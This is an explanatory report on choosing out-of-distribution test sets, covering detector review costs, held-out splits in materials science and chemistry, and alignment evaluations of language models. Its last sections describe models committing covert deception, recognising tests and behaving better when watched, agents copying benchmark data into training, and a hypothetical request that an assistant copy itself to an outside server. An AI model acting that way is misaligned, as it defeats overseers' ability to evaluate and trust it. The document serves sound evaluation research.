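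There is a strong case for predicting errors in runtime monitors, but a weaker one for doing so when choosing test sets. A developer who wants to know whether a model can handle unfamiliar inputs needs the ones it gets right as well as the ones it gets wrong. The restaurant reviews that the film-review classifier judged correctly are evidence of general skill, and a selection based on predicted errors would leave them out. When inputs belong to new classes, predicting errors is closer to detecting unfamiliar inputs because every label the classifier can give is wrong, but an error detector should also flag mistakes on in-distribution inputs.

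Researchers working on automated landing also use this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses Guérin and colleagues' definition and treats OOD detection as, at best, a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a newer kind of monitor. It checks whether the model's internal representation contains the features its predictions have been shown to depend on, and rejects the prediction if they are missing.

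This monitor could catch an ordinary-looking image that the model confidently classifies without the relevant evidence. It would be less useful for the dogs in the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks. If the classifier relies on fur to recognise cats, the monitor would accept a dog because dogs have fur too.

### The review load for 100,000 candidates

The effect of detector errors on human review depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a pool of 100,000 inputs contains 1,000 OOD inputs (1%) and 99,000 ID inputs. The 1% is an assumption, since a developer with an unlabelled pool doesn't know the true share. A detector that flags 5% of the ID inputs sends 4,950 of them to the reviewers. The table compares the two rates for EVA02-L, 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO.

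| | FPR@95 of 65% | FPR@95 of 16.9% |
|---|---|---|
| OOD items flagged | 350 | 831 |
| ID items flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Items to review | 5,300 | 5,781 |
| Share of reviewed items that are OOD | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| OOD items that reviewers never see | 650 | 169 |

Both detectors create a similar amount of review work, but the better one finds more than twice as many OOD items. Reviewing 5,300 items at half a minute each takes about 44 hours. If only 0.1% of the pool were OOD, the weaker detector would flag 5,030 items, of which 35 (0.7%) would be OOD. If 10% were OOD, it would flag 8,000 items, of which 3,500 (44%) would be OOD. Choosing a pool with a higher share of OOD items can therefore help more than using a better detector.

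The 5% figure also holds only if the ID inputs in the pool resemble those the developer used to set the threshold. When a developer searches for new classes, a pool from another website will contain inputs from known classes in an unfamiliar style. The detector may flag far more than 5% of these inputs.

Because most flagged items are ID, even careful reviewers can introduce many errors. If they accept every OOD item but also mistakenly accept 2% of the ID items, they would add 99 ID items to the 350 OOD items, so 22% of the test set would be ID. With the better detector, the same 99 mistakes would make up 11% of the set. A second review would cover only the accepted items, 449 with the first detector and 930 with the better one.

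Reviewing the flagged items, however carefully, won't reveal the 650 OOD items that the weaker detector missed. To estimate their number, the developer can have reviewers check a random sample of the 94,700 unflagged items. About 0.69% of these are OOD, so a sample of 500 would contain three or four on average. Checking that many takes about four hours and will usually show that the detector misses some OOD items, since the chance of finding none is only about 3%.

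A sample of 500 unflagged items gives only a rough estimate of how many outsiders the detector missed. If reviewers find three, the best estimate for all 94,700 unflagged items is about 570 (3/500 × 94,700), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 1,660. A sample of about 3,640 would contain 25 outsiders on average and reduce the standard error to about a fifth of the estimate. With the better detector, a sample of 500 would contain no outsiders about 41% of the time, even though 169 remain unflagged, so finding none is weak evidence that the detector has found them all.

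The outsiders in the random sample also belong in the test set, because they are examples of what the detector misses. In the first case, each one represents about 189 unflagged items, so it needs that weight in any estimate of a model's accuracy on all the outsiders in the pool.

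## Materials science: held-out chemistry that turned out to be close to the training data

Materials scientists usually choose a group of materials by its chemistry or crystal structure, remove the whole group from the training data, and test on it, rather than searching a pool for unfamiliar test items. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests with held-out groups and then checked where the held-out materials lay relative to the training data. They concluded that most of the tests only require a model to interpolate between materials in the training data.

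The models in these tests predict a crystal's formation energy from its composition and the arrangement of its atoms. Formation energy is the difference in energy between the compound and the pure elements it contains, given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. Researchers can calculate it from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow, so they train models on past results to screen new materials faster.

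Leaving every compound of one element out of the training data seems to guarantee unfamiliar test items. For example, a model trained on data without magnesium has had no examples of bonds between magnesium and any other atom.

### Results on more than 700 held-out groups

Li and colleagues held out materials by element, by period (a row of the periodic table), by group (a column), and by three levels of crystal symmetry. They skipped any held-out set with fewer than 200 materials. The data came from three databases of calculated energies: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000), and OQMD (about a million).

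The study compared five models. Random forest and XGBoost are ensembles of decision trees that use 273 hand-designed descriptors of each material. GMP is a neural network that works from electron density, ALIGNN is a graph neural network that treats atoms as connected points, and LLM-Prop is a language model that reads a text description of the crystal. LLM-Prop needed too much compute to train for every task.

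The main measure is the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here y is the calculated energy, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average energy of the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the test set's average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that held out a single element from the Materials Project, and XGBoost did so on 68%. ALIGNN scored between 0.95 and 0.97 even when the whole fourth, fifth or sixth period was held out. It also scored above 0.95 on every task that held out a space group, the finest of the three levels of symmetry.

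ALIGNN predicted bismuth compounds well, with an R² above 0.96 and an average error below 0.1 eV per atom. Hydrogen compounds were hard to predict, with an R² below zero, and fluorine and oxygen compounds were also difficult. Random forest ranked first or second among the models on these three elements, although it was the least accurate on ordinary test data from the Materials Project.

A model with a low R² can still make useful predictions. If the true energies of three materials are −3, −2 and −1 and a model predicts −2, −1 and 0, it ranks the materials perfectly but has an R² of 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen and oxygen were partly of this kind. Its predicted energies were systematically too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen.

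An R² of 0.95 can also reflect a substantial loss of accuracy. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on a random split of the Materials Project. If the test sets have the same spread of energies, a drop from 0.996 to 0.95 makes the root-mean-square error about 3.5 times as large (√(0.05/0.004)). The models were fairly accurate for most missing elements, but they probably would have been more accurate with those elements in the training data.

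### Why most missing elements caused little trouble

Most of the models, including ALIGNN and the tree ensembles, receive attributes of each element, such as its electronegativity and position in the periodic table. An element missing from the training data can therefore fall between others that are in it. Li and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 structures containing only the six metals from chromium to copper. With one metal left out at a time, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split. LLM-Prop, which receives element names as text, did worst on most of the single-element tasks, although it did much better on missing crystal structures.

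Symmetry is also a poor guide to whether a crystal is unfamiliar, because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one. A training set without cubic crystals can therefore still contain near-copies of them. To remove more of these near-copies, Li and colleagues also grouped crystals by their resemblance to known prototypes, which should exclude more of them. ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on every group except crystals resembling Heusler compounds, where it scored 0.86.

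A second model was trained to predict the first model's errors on the hard elements. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, its predictions depended much more on composition than on structure. This suggests that the relationship between chemistry and energy is different for these elements, so patterns learned from other compounds don't carry over.

### Locating the held-out materials

To find out whether the held-out materials were really far from the training data, Li and colleagues used the following procedure:

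1. Train a model without the chosen group.
2. Compute a feature vector for every training and test material. For ALIGNN, this is the representation that the trained network has learned. For XGBoost, it is the list of hand-designed descriptors, without those that are highly correlated with others.
3. Compress the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
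4. Estimate how densely the training materials surround each test material on this map.
5. Count a test material as outside the training region if the density is below 0.001.

They call a group "statistically OOD" if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and "representationally OOD" if its materials fall outside the training region on the map. Every held-out group is statistically OOD by design. The table shows the five groups that the 2024 preprint maps.

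| Held-out group | Database | Features | Inside the training region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 76 |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 13 |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | ALIGNN | 13 |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | ALIGNN | 92 |
| Period 5 | Materials Project | Descriptors | 93 |

The two groups that the models failed on lie mostly outside the training region, and the other three lie mostly inside it. The same pattern appears within groups. ALIGNN had an R² above 0.9 on the few oxygen compounds inside the region and close to 0 on the rest. It also did much worse on the 24% of magnesium compounds outside the region than on the others. The relationship holds only on average. For period 5, average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors.

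### More data and longer training

More data and longer training reduced the error for groups inside the training region, as they do on ordinary test data, but helped little or did harm for groups outside it. When XGBoost trained without fluorine compounds, its error on them fell for the first 20 training rounds and then rose, while its error on ordinary test data kept falling. ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold when the OQMD training set increased from 10,000 to a million materials. Its errors were centred near zero with the small training set, but with the large one it consistently predicted energies that were too high.

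Li and colleagues use these results to dispute a claim in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) that very large graph networks trained on simpler materials show "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities" on materials with more than four elements. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, 92% of such materials lay inside the training region. ALIGNN's error on them was lower than on ordinary test data and fell steadily with more training data. This is good evidence that the test is easy for ALIGNN, but Li and colleagues did not examine the networks in the 2023 paper, which could have abilities that this test doesn't measure.

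### Whether the explanation is circular

ALIGNN supplied both the predictions and the features for the maps. If the network represents oxygen badly, its energy predictions for oxygen compounds will be wrong, and those compounds may also appear far from the training data on the map. The errors and the distance would then have the same cause. A position inside the training region does not prove that a compound is familiar either, since a network can give unfamiliar inputs the features of familiar ones, as with the dogs that a classifier represented as cats.

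Calling a group OOD because models fail on it would be fully circular. No group could then be both unfamiliar and easy, and no result could contradict the explanation. Li and colleagues avoid this because their density estimate doesn't use the energies of the test materials. The hand-designed descriptors for period 5 also don't depend on the model's training. The accuracy difference within the magnesium group shows that the measure can identify weak spots in a task the model handles well overall.

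The evidence is still thin for a claim about most of 700 tasks. The preprint maps five of them and doesn't report how many lie mostly inside the training region. Assuming the rest are inside because the models did well on them would make the argument circular again. Li and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025.

They also never mapped the same group with both kinds of features, so we don't know whether the descriptors would place the same 24% of magnesium compounds outside the training region. The threshold of 0.001 is another weak point, because stretching a map to twice its width and height divides every density by four, which could move materials across the threshold without any change in their neighbours. A stronger test would be to fix the features and the threshold in advance, predict which groups will be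 hard, and then measure the errors of models that had no part in the choice.

Omee and colleagues (2024), in *Structure-based OOD materials property prediction benchmark study*, came closer to this by using distance to choose the test materials. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes splits of this kind. In one, researchers find materials in sparsely populated parts of a feature space, sort them into 50 clusters, and take one from each along with its nearest neighbours. The clusters provide variety, and moving the neighbours into the test set removes near-copies from the training data. Graph networks did much worse on Omee and colleagues' test sets than on ordinary ones, with up to five times the error on some splits.

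### The same elements with different encodings

Later experiments show that the difficulty of a missing element depends heavily on how the model represents it. Mahdavi, Honavar and Morgan (*Beyond training data*, 2025) trained two graph networks, MACE and SchNet, that normally learn a separate vector for each element. If an element is missing from the training data, its vector keeps its random starting value. They removed three random sets of eight or nine elements and tested the networks on compounds that contained them. Even at its best point in training, MACE's average error was between 0.37 and 0.43 eV per atom. When they replaced the learned vectors with 58 known properties of each element, such as atomic radius and melting point, the error fell to between 0.07 and 0.11. With the full training data, it was about 0.02.

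*Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compared several element encodings in ALIGNN. Kangming Li also led the 2024 study. The table shows the average error in eV per atom for four held-out elements. "One-hot" encoding gives each element an arbitrary label that carries no chemical information. The last column shows the highest error among the other encodings, which do carry such information.

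| Held-out element | No element information | One-hot | Worst chemical encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.393 | 0.373 | 0.287 |
| Iodine | 0.491 | 0.976 | 0.362 |
| Oxygen | 0.923 | 2.829 | 0.751 |
| Hydrogen | 2.639 | 2.763 | 1.876 |

Iodine was only moderately hard in the 2024 study, but the network did worse on it with one-hot labels than with no element information. The iodine compounds were the same under every encoding, so whether their unfamiliarity matters depends on the representation as well as the chemistry. A developer who calls the test set OOD should name both. Hydrogen remained hard with every encoding in the table, so a better encoding doesn't remove all of the difficulty.

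Zhao and Li then returned a few compounds of the missing element to the training data. Adding two compounds cut the error by more than 75% for hydrogen and for a group containing fluorine, chlorine and bromine. With ten, the error fell below 0.2 eV per atom for all six held-out groups, and the choice of encoding hardly mattered any more.

Adding a million materials without hydrogen made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse, but adding ten materials with hydrogen corrected most of the error, which limits the 2024 finding about training data. The 2024 study also suggested that simple linear corrections could fix the systematic errors. Zhao and Li fitted such a correction to ten hydrogen compounds, and the error fell from 1.62 to 0.59. Retraining on the same ten compounds brought it down to 0.14.

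A developer who wants to hold out an element therefore has to remove every compound that contains it. Ten overlooked compounds would be only 0.01% of a training set of 100,000, but they could make a hard test easy.

### Can detectors recognise the experts' groups?

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested whether detectors can tell expert-chosen groups from the training data. They held out groups such as oxides, carbides and cubic crystals, and trained four kinds of graph network to predict five properties. Fifteen detectors then scored the materials using the networks' features. The best detector, which measured similarity to the closest training material, had an average AUROC of only 0.531.

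In 111 of the 264 combinations of group, property and network, the average error on the held-out group was no higher than on ordinary test materials, which fits the conclusion that many expert-chosen groups are easy. In the other 153, the best detector tended to work better where the error had increased more, and the size of the increase explained 45% of the variation in the detector's AUROC. In these tests, distance from the training data is therefore related to difficulty but is a poor substitute for it.

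The detectors also stayed within about 0.05 of chance on test sets built with the clustering methods of Omee and colleagues. If this result is right, a material can be far from the training data in one feature space but close to it in another, and the lack of a same-task comparison in the 2024 study is an important omission.

Two anomalies in the reported errors cast doubt on the results, however. Two of the fifteen grouping rules, "cubic" and "high space group", select the same crystals, yet ALIGNN's reported error in predicting the logarithm of the shear modulus (a measure of stiffness) for those held-out crystals is 0.119 under one rule and 0.081 under the other. In a collection of perovskites, two networks have identical errors for the oxide and nitride groups, which contain different materials. A mistake in assigning materials to groups could explain this, and would also push AUROC towards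 0.5. The low scores need an independent check before anyone uses them to dismiss detectors for materials.

### Scaffold splits for molecules

Chemists who test models on small molecules often hold out scaffolds. A molecule's Bemis–Murcko scaffold consists of its rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Molecules with the same scaffold are kept together in either the training set or the test set. As with crystal symmetry, a small change can produce a new category. Replacing one carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen gives a different scaffold, although the two molecules may be almost the same.

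The usual check is Tanimoto similarity, which compares the sets of small substructures, A and B, in two molecules:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one molecule has 40 substructures, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. The table shows, for three collections, the similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule. The first two rows come from *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) and the last from *Monroe* (2026).

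| Collection | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 (median) | 0.765 | 0.629 |
| hERG (median) | 0.784 | 0.658 |
| Polaris (mean) | 0.532 | 0.443 |

Scaffold splits move the test molecules away from the training data. But test molecules in the scaffold split of CDK2 are closer to the training data than those in the random split of Polaris. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a median and the other a mean, but it shows that the name of a splitting rule is a poor guide to how far the test molecules are from the training data. About two thirds of the molecules in Polaris have a scaffold that no other molecule shares, so keeping molecules with the same scaffold together barely restricts the split.

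The effect on accuracy also varies. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), scaffold splits raised a model's error by 38% on one collection, 83% on another and only 4% on a third, which covers how molecules divide between oil and water. The researchers suggest that this property depends mostly on small local groups of atoms, which occur on many different scaffolds. If so, the model could have seen the groups that matter during training even when a test molecule's scaffold is new.

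Two measures can even give conflicting results for the same split. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that loss, which measures how improbable molecules are under a model, was only about 2% higher on held-out scaffolds than on a random test set. By this measure, which is similar to the scores behind Likelihood Splits, the held-out molecules are barely unusual. But under a chemical version of FID, the distance between model-generated molecules and the test set was 13.9 for the held-out scaffolds and 5.1 for the random set. The model almost never generated molecules with the held-out scaffolds.

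Developers can also split molecules by distance directly. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes Butina clustering, which uses Tanimoto similarity to find the molecules with the most close neighbours, groups those neighbours around them, and keeps each cluster on one side of the split. Molecules at the edges of two clusters can still resemble each other, so developers should check nearest-neighbour similarity across the split afterwards. The check is more informative with features that weren't used in the clustering, because a split will tend to show a gap in the features used to make it.

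The benchmark in *Learning to Select Source Domains* (2026) groups 1,247 scaffolds into 12 clusters by their physical and chemical properties. The researchers fixed the split first and used distance thresholds only as a later check. This kept them from adjusting the clusters until the distances looked right, but these properties could still be a poor measure of unfamiliarity.

Expert categories can also force researchers to discard data. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) sorted semiconductors by the elements they contain and had to discard 451 of 1,705 because they fitted several categories or none. As an alternative, it grouped the materials by their features and held out the cluster furthest from the overall average. This assigns every material to a group, but the held-out group may have no clear chemical meaning.

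*BOOM* (2025) avoids having to choose features by holding out molecules with the rarest values of the property the model predicts, usually the very high and very low values. No learned representation affects the split, so the objection about circularity doesn't apply. However, a molecule with an extreme value may closely resemble one in the training data, so the test measures whether a model can predict values unlike those it was trained on, rather than how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

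## Language models: held-out tests when the training data cannot be checked

A chemist who wants to hold out hydrogen can list every compound in the database that contains it. People outside the company can't do this for most current language models, because developers train them on trillions of words, largely from the web, and seldom publish the text or a full account of its sources. An outsider who writes a new question about Java can't show that the training data contains no similar question. Even the developer, who has the text, would have to rule out copies, translations and forum discussions of the same question.

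### Two sets of reference data

Developers call the training on this mass of text "pre-training". In post-training, they train the model further on material chosen to shape its behaviour, such as example conversations and tasks with graded answers. This material is a second set of reference data, and an item can be in-distribution (ID) for one set and out-of-distribution (OOD) for the other. Suppose a user tries to persuade an assistant to copy itself to an outside server. Novels and forum posts contain many such scenes, so the request is probably ID for the pre-training text. If the post-training data contain only ordinary conversations and coding tasks, the request is OOD for those data.

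Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, mostly concern the post-training data. A developer who calls such a test OOD should say which data it falls outside and, if possible, how far. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* explains why the distance matters, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is only just outside the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside it. According to the post, most evaluations of language models are like the first fork. If a network was trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between its training examples, much as most magnesium compounds did for ALIGNN.

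In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) restricted a safety monitor's training data so that they knew it contained none of the failures in their tests.

### Searching public training text

A few developers do publish their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, releases the data used to train its Olmo models. Researchers can then search the training text for a test item, as Algayres and colleagues did for single words.

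The simplest search looks for matching passages. It takes every run of n consecutive words in the item and calculates the share that also occurs in the training text C. For an item of T words, that share is

$$c_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-n+1} \mathbf{1}\big[\,x_i \dots x_{i+n-1} \in C\,\big]$$

A sorted index makes this fast even for trillions of words. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model has trained on the passage, but the lack of one proves little. For example, if n is 8, a 20-word question that appears in the training text has 13 runs of eight words, and all of them match. If someone changes the tenth word, eight of the runs no longer match and the share falls to 5/13, or 38%. Changing the seventh and fourteenth words instead brings it to zero, although the question is almost the same. Shorter runs are more likely to still match after editing, but they also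 match common phrases unrelated to the question.

A search by meaning can find reworded copies. Researchers compute a feature vector f for each training document and each test item, and measure the distance to the nearest document:

$$d(x) = \min_{z \in C} \big(1 - \cos(f(x), f(z))\big)$$

This is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1. A billion documents with 1,000 features each need about two terabytes at two bytes per feature, so a well-equipped research group can store them. To interpret a distance of, say, 0.2, researchers need to know how far ordinary documents from the same sources, kept out of training, lie from their own nearest neighbours. They can then set a threshold as for any other OOD score.

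The nearest document is usually the closest in topic, but it may not give away the answer. For a question about what a Java program does when it divides by zero, the closest match might be a general tutorial on arithmetic in Java, while the answer is in a longer thread about crash reports. People therefore have to read several matches for each item. Reading ten documents for each of 300 items takes 25 hours at half a minute per document. The search also has to cover the post-training data, because a test item could be absent from the web text and still resemble an exercise that the developer wrote.

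### Perplexity, dates and new questions

Without the training text, researchers must rely on indirect evidence. One option is perplexity, which is closely related to the score used in Likelihood Splits. But repetitive text has low perplexity whether or not the model has trained on it, a problem that text detectors share. Measuring perplexity also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for user-supplied text.

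A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* had spent a couple of years asking researchers how to identify what is OOD for a language model and had found no good answer. The commenter considers perplexity "tautological" because it defines unfamiliar inputs as those that are unfamiliar to the model. The objection is fair if the tested model supplies the score, but the test can still show whether unfamiliar wording goes with errors, since a model could answer high-perplexity questions correctly. Taking the score from a separate model avoids the circularity, but the score then measures distance from the separate model's training data.

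Dates give firmer evidence, because a text written after a developer collected the training data can't be in it word for word. But the text can repeat older material, and the developer may have added newer text in post-training. A model with web access can also find answers published after its training ended. Anthropic found such cases when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test in which models answer difficult questions by searching the web. In one configuration, an improved check flagged 11 more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, the model still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

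Researchers can also write new items and keep them private. These items can't have been copied from the training data, but they may still resemble it, since a new question can rely on familiar methods. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam may do so. The problem is probably worse when a language model writes the items, because it tends to produce text typical of its own training data, which may overlap heavily with the tested model's.

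### Held-out benchmarks for ten alignment failures

Researchers in two recent alignment studies claim that their results hold out of distribution. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes AI agents that search for ways to train other models to behave better. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small model. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks, and the agent used the scores to choose what to propose next. For each failure, the best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

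The score on a benchmark b is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the score before the new training. A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of three gaps scores 32%, and one that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

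For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose one more benchmark themselves and kept it from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks used for tuning, but come from a different domain or contain new scenarios. For example, lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie involve different mechanisms, so a test of one would not suit a method tuned on the other. These criteria resemble the earlier rule that test items should be distant but still belong to the task.

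| Failure | Held-out benchmark | Difference from the tuning benchmarks | Gap closed in tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | MACHIAVELLI | Choices in text adventures | 96 |
| Deception | DeceptionBench | New reasons to deceive | 82 |
| Prompt injection | InjecAgent | An agent that uses tools | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | StrongREJECT | New family of attacks, new grading | 67 |
| Social bias | Scenes with two people | New format and occupations | 60 |
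| Privacy violation | Part of PrivaCI-Bench | A regulation not used in tuning | 57 |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI | Games not used in tuning | 41 |
| Hallucination | SummEdits | Checking summaries | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | SciQ | Science questions | 39 |
| Sycophancy | SYCON-Bench | New data, repeated pushback | 26 |

On all ten held-out benchmarks, the method with the best tuning score beat the model without the new training. However, some tests differ more from the tuning data than others. For power seeking and privacy, the agents tuned on other parts of the same benchmark, so those tests are closer to a conventional split than the prompt injection test, where the model goes from reading text to using tools.

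Neither criterion uses a measured distance, and "different domain" is a label that the researchers assigned, much like "contains oxygen" in materials science. Measuring the distance from the new training data would have been easy. One of the agents' methods for deception trains on roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and a benchmark in the study has about 200 items on average. Comparing every item with every example therefore takes at most 520,000 distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. People would still have to read the closest pairs, because a single distance combines the change of scenario, which should be large, with the change of mechanism, which should be small.

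The benchmarks also differ in how likely the model is to have seen them in pre-training. DeceptionBench dates from 2025 and Gemma 2, the model tested on it, from 2024, so the benchmark can't be in Gemma 2's original training data. SciQ dates from 2017, so Olmo 3, the model tested on it, could well have trained on its questions. Researchers could check, because the Olmo data are public. Any questions the model memorised in pre-training would raise its score both before and after the new training, so memorisation alone can't explain the improvement.

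The best evidence that the benchmarks differ in ways that matter comes from an experiment in which the agents tuned their methods on only one benchmark. For prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions to the model, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used for tuning. It widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The winning methods changed scores on the other benchmarks by an average of less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods tuned on several benchmarks at once carried over to the held-out one. These results depend on the methods as well as the benchmarks, so calling a benchmark distant because a method fails on it would repeat the circular argument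 from materials science.

The agents may well have read about the held-out benchmarks, since all of them could search the web and some began by surveying the literature on each failure, including its standard benchmarks. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data. Reviewers based on language models confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, including 10 where an agent had copied a benchmark's format in its training data. None of these 10 reached the top three for its failure, so such copying is unlikely to explain the main results.

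Before using a candidate benchmark, the researchers also read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. This is enough to notice serious faults in a benchmark, but not to find every invalid item. If 10 of 200 items are invalid, a random sample of 25 will miss all of them about a quarter of the time.

### Audits with newly invented scenarios

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, talks to another over several turns and tries to provoke a given kind of behaviour. For each failure, they gave the auditor a description of the mechanism and told it to invent a new scenario. A judge then rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. With the selected methods, the small models did better than the untrained ones on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

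For two failures, the researchers audited weaker methods as well, with 100 conversations for each. The table gives the average ratings.

| Method's rank by tuning score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods ranked in the middle on the tuning benchmarks did about as well in the audits as those at the top. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit of a higher ranking levels off. The similar audit results could be partly due to luck, which helps a method reach the top of a long list.

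The audits are newer and more varied than any fixed benchmark, but they aren't necessarily far from the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios and judged the responses, so the test would miss kinds of deception that the model rarely generates, and any behaviour it misjudges would be misjudged throughout. Having people read a sample of the conversations would reveal errors in judgement, but they would have to write scenarios themselves to find the missing ones.

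### Covert actions in environments built by different researchers

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Current models seldom carry out long plans of that kind, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against such actions.

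In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) describes the training environments as simple and narrow. Each gave the model a task it could complete only by breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the conflict. Almost identical environments, in which the model could complete the task openly, kept it from learning to refuse everything. The test environments, more than 180 in 26 evaluations, were broader and less artificial. They covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misreported facts and other failures.

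OpenAI considers the tests OOD because different researchers built them, with different methods and for different uses. This is a better safeguard than having one team split its own scenarios, since that team's habits would probably appear in both halves. However, the researchers were separated by role, not by organisation. Apollo led the evaluations and also built training environments, and both teams had access to the training and test data. The claim that the tests differ enough from the training data again rests on how researchers made them. It isn't backed by a measurement, although the researchers had everything they needed to make one. The tests are also OOD only relative to the new training environments. Both models had already been through OpenAI's usual alignment training, which may have included similar situations.

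The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. For every flagged case, Apollo's staff read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and counted the case only if that reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn says this took six people several days, and that a looser standard would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the relative improvement about the same.

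The improvement was much smaller on a set of OpenAI conversations that represent ordinary use of ChatGPT, in which a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. The training lowered the rate of deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the test environments. OpenAI warns that the two reductions come from different methods and aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why they differ. One possible explanation is that the models recognised the constructed environments as tests.

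### Recognising a test

A model trained in artificial scenarios can improve on a new artificial scenario because it has learned to be honest, or because it has learned to be honest when a situation looks like a test of honesty. Both explain good results in training and testing, but only the first would carry over to real use. Changing the topic or task doesn't show which one the model learned if the new scenarios also look like tests.

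In the Apollo study, the share of cases in which o3's reasoning stated that it was being tested rose from roughly 2% before the training to about 5% afterwards. Hobbhahn counted only explicit statements about a test of honesty or alignment. These cases alone can't explain the result, since if o3 had behaved honestly in the 5% and as before in the rest, its rate would have fallen only from 13% to about 12.4%. But a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In another talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn raises the possibility that when a model mentions the test in 20% of cases, the other 80% may not be trustworthy either. OpenAI also warns, in a post on what it calls metagaming, that such reasoning may not remain readable in the chain of thought as training continues.

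Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed statements about being evaluated from a model's reasoning and let it continue, and less frequent when they inserted such statements. This shows that recognising an evaluation changes the model's behaviour, but not how much of the thirtyfold improvement that recognition accounts for.

This is a particular problem for selection by OOD score, because the highest-scoring scenarios include both plausible rare events and contrived ones. For example, an assistant might have to approve a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed halfway through an email exchange, which is unusual but could easily happen. A mailbox in which every message reveals part of a secret plan is also unusual, but it looks like something an evaluator wrote. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly asks whether very unusual test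 cases will look fake to a model and so reveal that it is being tested.

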